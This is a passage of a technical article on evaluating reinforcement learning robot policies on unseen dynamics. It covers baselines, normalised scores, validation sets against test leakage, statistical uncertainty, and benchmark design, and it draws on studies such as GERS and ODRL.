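- **A policy that receives the true context.** If it does well where a policy with a context encoder does badly, the encoder probably failed to identify the dynamics.
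- **A domain-randomised policy without context information.** If it comes close to the specialist, the test requires little adaptation.
- **The nearest training policy.** This is the specialist for the training context most similar to the test context. If it does well, training already contained a suitable behaviour.

The nearest training policy is easy to pick for a mass of 2.1, but not for a dead front foot. For discrete variants, a designer can instead run every training specialist on the test robot and report the best one. This shows whether any specialist had a suitable behaviour, but it isn't a deployable method because the choice depends on the test results.

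*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* includes a less common control, which searches for the code that gives the policy the highest return on the test robot. The search needs trials on that robot, so it isn't zero-shot, but it helps diagnose failures because it bypasses the encoder. If the search finds a good code, the policy can control the robot and the encoder is at fault, whereas if no code works, a better encoder would not help.

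A policy that receives the true context can score lower than one that doesn't, so its score is not an upper bound. Mráz and Biedenkapp trained ordinary PPO policies on a two-legged walker with three payload positions. Policies that observed the position had a typical return of 31, compared with 92 for those that didn't. The researchers suspect that the policies that observed the position overfitted to the three training values. Input scaling can add to the problem if an unfamiliar payload produces an input outside the normal range, so they scaled the context to between −1 and 1 using limits wider than any test value.

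Specialists can perform poorly too. On the altered robot hands in ODRL, SAC learned nothing useful even after five million steps of training directly on the test hand. Lyu and colleagues therefore took their expert data from DARC, a method that also learns from the standard hand. Training on an easier robot can evidently help a policy learn to control a harder one, but a specialist trains only on the test robot. In Ant-wind, other policies beat the specialists in four of the five held-out directions.

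### A score between a baseline and the specialist

Returns from different robots become easier to compare on a common scale. For a test context $c$, let $J_c$ be the return of the policy under test, $B_c$ the return of a baseline and $S_c$ the return of the specialist. The normalised score is

$$n_c = \frac{J_c - B_c}{S_c - B_c}$$

It is 0 if the policy matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the specialist. Lyu and colleagues use this formula, multiplied by 100, and their baseline is a policy that acts at random.

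The following returns are invented. They describe a HalfCheetah tested with a heavy body and with a dead front foot.

| Policy (invented returns) | Heavy body | Dead front foot |
|---|---|---|
| random actions | 0 | 0 |
| best training specialist | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| domain-randomised policy | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| policy with the true context | 2,800 | 1,500 |
| policy under test, with an encoder | 2,400 | 1,800 |
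| specialist | 3,000 | 2,000 |

By raw return, the policy under test does better with the heavy body. With random actions as the baseline, it does better with the dead foot, because 1,800/2,000 is 90% and 2,400/3,000 is only 80%. With the domain-randomised policy as the baseline, the order reverses again:

$$\frac{2400-2000}{3000-2000} = 40\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1800-1700}{2000-1700} = 33\%$$

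Both baselines are valid. Comparing the policy with random actions measures how well it controls the robot overall, while comparing it with the domain-randomised policy measures how much of the possible gain from adaptation it achieves.

With the heavy body, the policy that receives the true context scores 400 points higher than the encoder policy, so the encoder policy might do better if it identified the mass more accurately. With the dead foot, the true-context policy does worse than the domain-randomised policy, which suggests that it responds badly to an unfamiliar label.

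The score becomes unreliable when the specialist barely beats the baseline. In the dead-foot example, the difference is only 300 points. If an unlucky training run had left the specialist at 1,900, the second score would have risen from 33% to 50% with no change in the policy under test. A score above 100% is a clear sign that the specialist is not an upper bound. A better reference is the highest return that any policy reached on that robot. The designer should run that policy again on fresh episodes, since the highest of many noisy averages is probably too high.

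### Choosing settings without the test contexts

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the length of the history or the time to stop training. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is too high an estimate for robots that nobody has tried yet, because the researcher used the test contexts to choose the policy. To avoid this, the researcher can make all choices on a third set of contexts, the validation set, and then run the test once.

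Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built their method around a validation set. They scaled two properties of each robot by factors between 0.1 and 3.0. For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, these were torso mass and floor friction. The policy trains only on the standard robot, while 25 modified versions are used for validation and another 100 for testing.

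Their method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of the robot's observations and actions to the reward during training. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 60 sets of weights, and PPO trains briefly with each. The algorithm then receives a single number for each policy, its average return on the validation robots under the original reward, and uses these numbers to propose better weights. The best policy becomes the starting point for the next round, for up to 100 rounds.

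The table gives mean test returns and standard deviations over five runs. The domain-randomised policy was trained on the standard robot and the 25 validation robots.

| Robot | PPO, standard robot only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1260 ± 298 | 1674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2563 ± 1462 | 4956 ± 1759 | 3992 ± 619 |
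| Ant | 2155 ± 456 | 2741 ± 511 | 2566 ± 373 |

GERS's choices pass the leakage check because only the validation robots influenced the weights. Selecting from up to 6,000 candidate policies on the same 25 robots could easily have favoured policies that suit those robots in particular. But the test returns rose with the validation returns, so there is no sign that this happened.

The baseline is less clean because Usaratniwart and colleagues used test results to decide when to stop training it. They trained the domain-randomised policy for 50 million steps because its test curve had levelled off by then. The effect is probably small, since they stopped on a plateau and not at a peak. They had no validation robots left for choosing when to stop because the policy had trained on all of them. A fourth set of robots would have solved this.

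The validation and test robots also come from the same range, so the result supports a claim only about new robots within that range. The researchers tested robots outside it separately, on a grid with factors of up to 4.5. On most tasks GERS still did well when one factor exceeded 3.0, but its returns dropped sharply when both factors did.

Two other differences make it hard to attribute the gains to the new reward. GERS used up to about 490 million training steps in its search, compared with 30 million for plain PPO. It also kept the best of 60 policies in every round, which might help even if the reward never changed. The researchers acknowledge this and propose running the same selection with the original reward.

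If the test set lies outside the training range, the validation set should too. For example, a designer could train at mass scales from 0.8 to 1.2, choose settings at 1.3 and 1.4, and test at 1.5 and 1.6. Validation at 1.1 would favour settings that interpolate well, and these may be the wrong ones for extrapolation.

When the variants are disabled joints, the validation failure, like the test failure, must be absent from training. HalfCheetah has six joints, so a designer can hold out two at a time, one for validation and one for testing. There are 15 such pairs, and each training run can be used twice by swapping the two roles. Comparing ten settings this way would take 150 training runs.

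Retraining a winning setting with new random seeds removes only part of the bias. Mráz and Biedenkapp searched automatically through 240 training schedules for CartPole, with four runs each, then retrained the best 20 with ten runs each. The ranking changed substantially, and some apparent winners did worse than plain training. The new runs corrected for luck in training but couldn't correct for a schedule that happened to suit the particular pole lengths, because the researchers used the same lengths throughout.

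Results also depend on when in training the policy is tested. On long poles, plain training often did best early in the run and then got worse around the midpoint. The researchers report the final policy's scores as their main results, because picking the best point in the run would require knowing the test scores during training.

### Many episodes in four variants are still four contexts

Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 episodes on each of four damaged robots. The 4,000 episodes give a very precise average for those four robots, but they contain no information about a fifth. If the test contexts are a random draw from a larger set, the standard error of the average return satisfies

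$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{C\,E}$$

where $C$ is the number of contexts, $E$ is the number of episodes in each, $\sigma_c$ is the spread of true average returns between contexts and $\sigma_e$ is the spread between episodes in one context. More episodes shrink only the second term. The table uses invented spreads of 600 between contexts and 300 between episodes.

| Contexts | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error |
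|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 304 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 106 |
| 16 | 30 | 480 | 151 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 62 |

Running 100 times as many episodes on the same four robots reduces the error by about 1%, while dividing the original 40 episodes among 40 robots reduces it by almost two-thirds. The last two rows use the numbers of contexts and episodes from the CartPole and GERS studies. With these spreads, the GERS design would be more than twice as precise despite having fewer episodes.

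The formula doesn't apply if the tested variants are the only ones of interest. A designer who wants to know how well a policy controls an Ant that has lost any one leg can test all four cases. The first term then disappears, but the results don't support claims about other kinds of damage. Kirk and colleagues warn against the extreme case of a single test context, because researchers can end up with an algorithm that suits only that context.

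Training runs are a separate source of uncertainty. Two policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds can perform very differently, and testing only one of them on 100 robots doesn't reveal this. A report should therefore give the number of training runs, test contexts and episodes per context. To estimate the combined uncertainty, a researcher can repeatedly resample both the runs and the contexts with replacement, recompute the average each time and measure how much it varies.

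Too few runs can make a statistical test pointless. Usaratniwart and colleagues compared GERS with PPO and with domain randomisation on four tasks, which makes eight comparisons. To allow for this, they required a p-value below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. They used a rank test, which considers only the order of the results. Ten results can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so even if every GERS run beats every PPO run, the two-sided p-value is

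$$\frac{2}{252} = 0.0079$$

The study had too few runs per method for any difference, however large, to be significant. Six runs per method would have lowered the smallest possible p-value to 2/924, or 0.0022. Against PPO on both the inverted pendulum and Hopper, GERS reached the smallest p-value possible with the study's actual number of runs, which means every GERS run beat every PPO run. The evidence for GERS over plain PPO on those two tasks is therefore fairly good, despite the lack of significance.

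Comparing methods on the same contexts also helps. If one policy beats another by about 100 points on each of 20 robots, it is clearly better even when the robots' returns range from 500 to 3,000. Comparing only the two averages, each with its own large error, would hide the advantage.

### Averages and worst cases

Mráz and Biedenkapp summarise their results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the values and averages the rest. This prevents one failed training run from dominating the result. In their main comparison, they average each run over all contexts before trimming the runs, so every context still counts.

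Trimming the contexts instead would be risky. With 16 pole lengths, it would discard the four on which the policy did worst, and finding those is one of the main purposes of testing on unseen dynamics.

An average over all contexts can also hide where a method helps. On CartPole, the training schedules brought only modest gains for short and familiar poles and larger gains for long ones. Separate averages for each side of the training range, or separate results for each disabled joint, would show where a method helps.

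The average return in the worst context should be reported separately, because an engineer may care more about a robot that falls than about one that runs slightly slower. For the same policy, the worst of 100 contexts will usually be lower than the worst of four, so worst cases are comparable only between tests with the same contexts. In large tests, the return that 90% of contexts exceed is a more stable measure. With few episodes per context, the lowest average also partly reflects bad luck, and new episodes in that context give a fairer estimate.

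### When every method scores near zero

A test can't distinguish between methods if all of them fail. In AntMaze, the Ant has to walk through a maze and receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal, so a policy that almost reaches the goal gets the same score as one that never leaves the start. Lyu and colleagues kept the robot the same, changed the layout of the walls between training and testing, and found that no algorithm achieved meaningful returns. This result doesn't show that the methods are equally good, or that new layouts are harder than new masses.

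SAC also failed to reach the goal when trained directly in the new maze for five million steps. With that policy as the specialist, both $S_c$ and $B_c$ would be about zero and the normalised score would be undefined. To record successful runs, the researchers had to combine a policy that walks to nearby points with a planner that chooses those points.

The same kind of maze can be informative in another setting. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on recorded data and tests on six medium-sized mazes. Its method scores 398.8 in total with one set of recordings and 416.4 with another, or about 66 and 69 per maze on the normalised scale.

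Zero scores from some methods don't show that a test is too hard. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare 13 methods that learn from recordings of AntMaze, with no change of dynamics. In the two large mazes, five of the methods score exactly 0, but another, FQL, scores 84 and 83. A researcher who tried only those five could conclude that the mazes are impossible. Before deciding that a test is too hard, researchers should try a method of a different type as well as a specialist.

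Leaving out such a task is reasonable if the researchers say so. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) excludes a task in which a robot hand moves an object, because its own method and earlier ones all score near zero. The exclusion barely affects the ranking but raises every method's average. Researchers can instead make the test easier until scores separate, for example by starting with a hip limited to 24° instead of 6°. In a maze, they could also give partial credit based on the remaining distance to the goal.

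The opposite problem occurs when every method scores close to the maximum. If a six-legged robot walks normally after losing any one motor under every method, we can't tell from those results which method would cope better with losing two.

### Controllable factors and generated variety

Kirk and colleagues recommend that designers combine controllable factors with procedural generation, in which a program builds each context from a random seed. Procedural generation makes it easy to produce varied contexts, but a researcher who controls only the seed can decide only how many seeds to use for training. The researcher can't hold out heavy robots, or confirm that a combination in the test never occurred in training. In the designs the survey prefers, the researcher sets the factors under study and the program fills in the details. One of its examples is Obstacle Tower, a game in which a program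 generates the floor plans while researchers control the visual appearance.

For walking robots, a program could generate 200 bodies with slightly different limb lengths and weights. The designer would set the total mass and the disabled joint separately and vary both in training. The designer would test the policy on each unseen body with a new mass and a joint failure seen in training, with a mass seen in training and a new failure, and with both new. All the tests would use the same bodies and training set, with enough contexts to estimate averages properly. None of the ten tests in the first table does all of this.

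The survey counted 55 test environments, of which 19 varied the dynamics and only one varied the dynamics alone. It recommends that researchers state exactly which contexts they used for training and testing, since two studies can use the same environment with different splits. The old HalfCheetah labels "moderate" and "extreme" caused confusion about which split a study had used.

The recommendation has drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues note that exposing the factors inside an existing generator can take considerable work, and that generators can produce impossible or trivial tasks. For example, a generated robot may be too weak to walk, so the designer needs specialists for at least a sample of the bodies.

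A more serious objection is that designers can only control the factors they think of. A policy may do well on every mass and joint change they list and still fail when a cable catches on a leg. Real changes also tend to occur together, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is limited because it makes only one type of change at a time. Generated variants help only if the generator includes such events.

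Controlling the parameters does not guarantee control over the dynamics, since changes in mass and motor strength can cancel out. But this problem supports the survey's advice, because a researcher who can set the two separately can discover the cancellation, which is impossible with random seeds alone.
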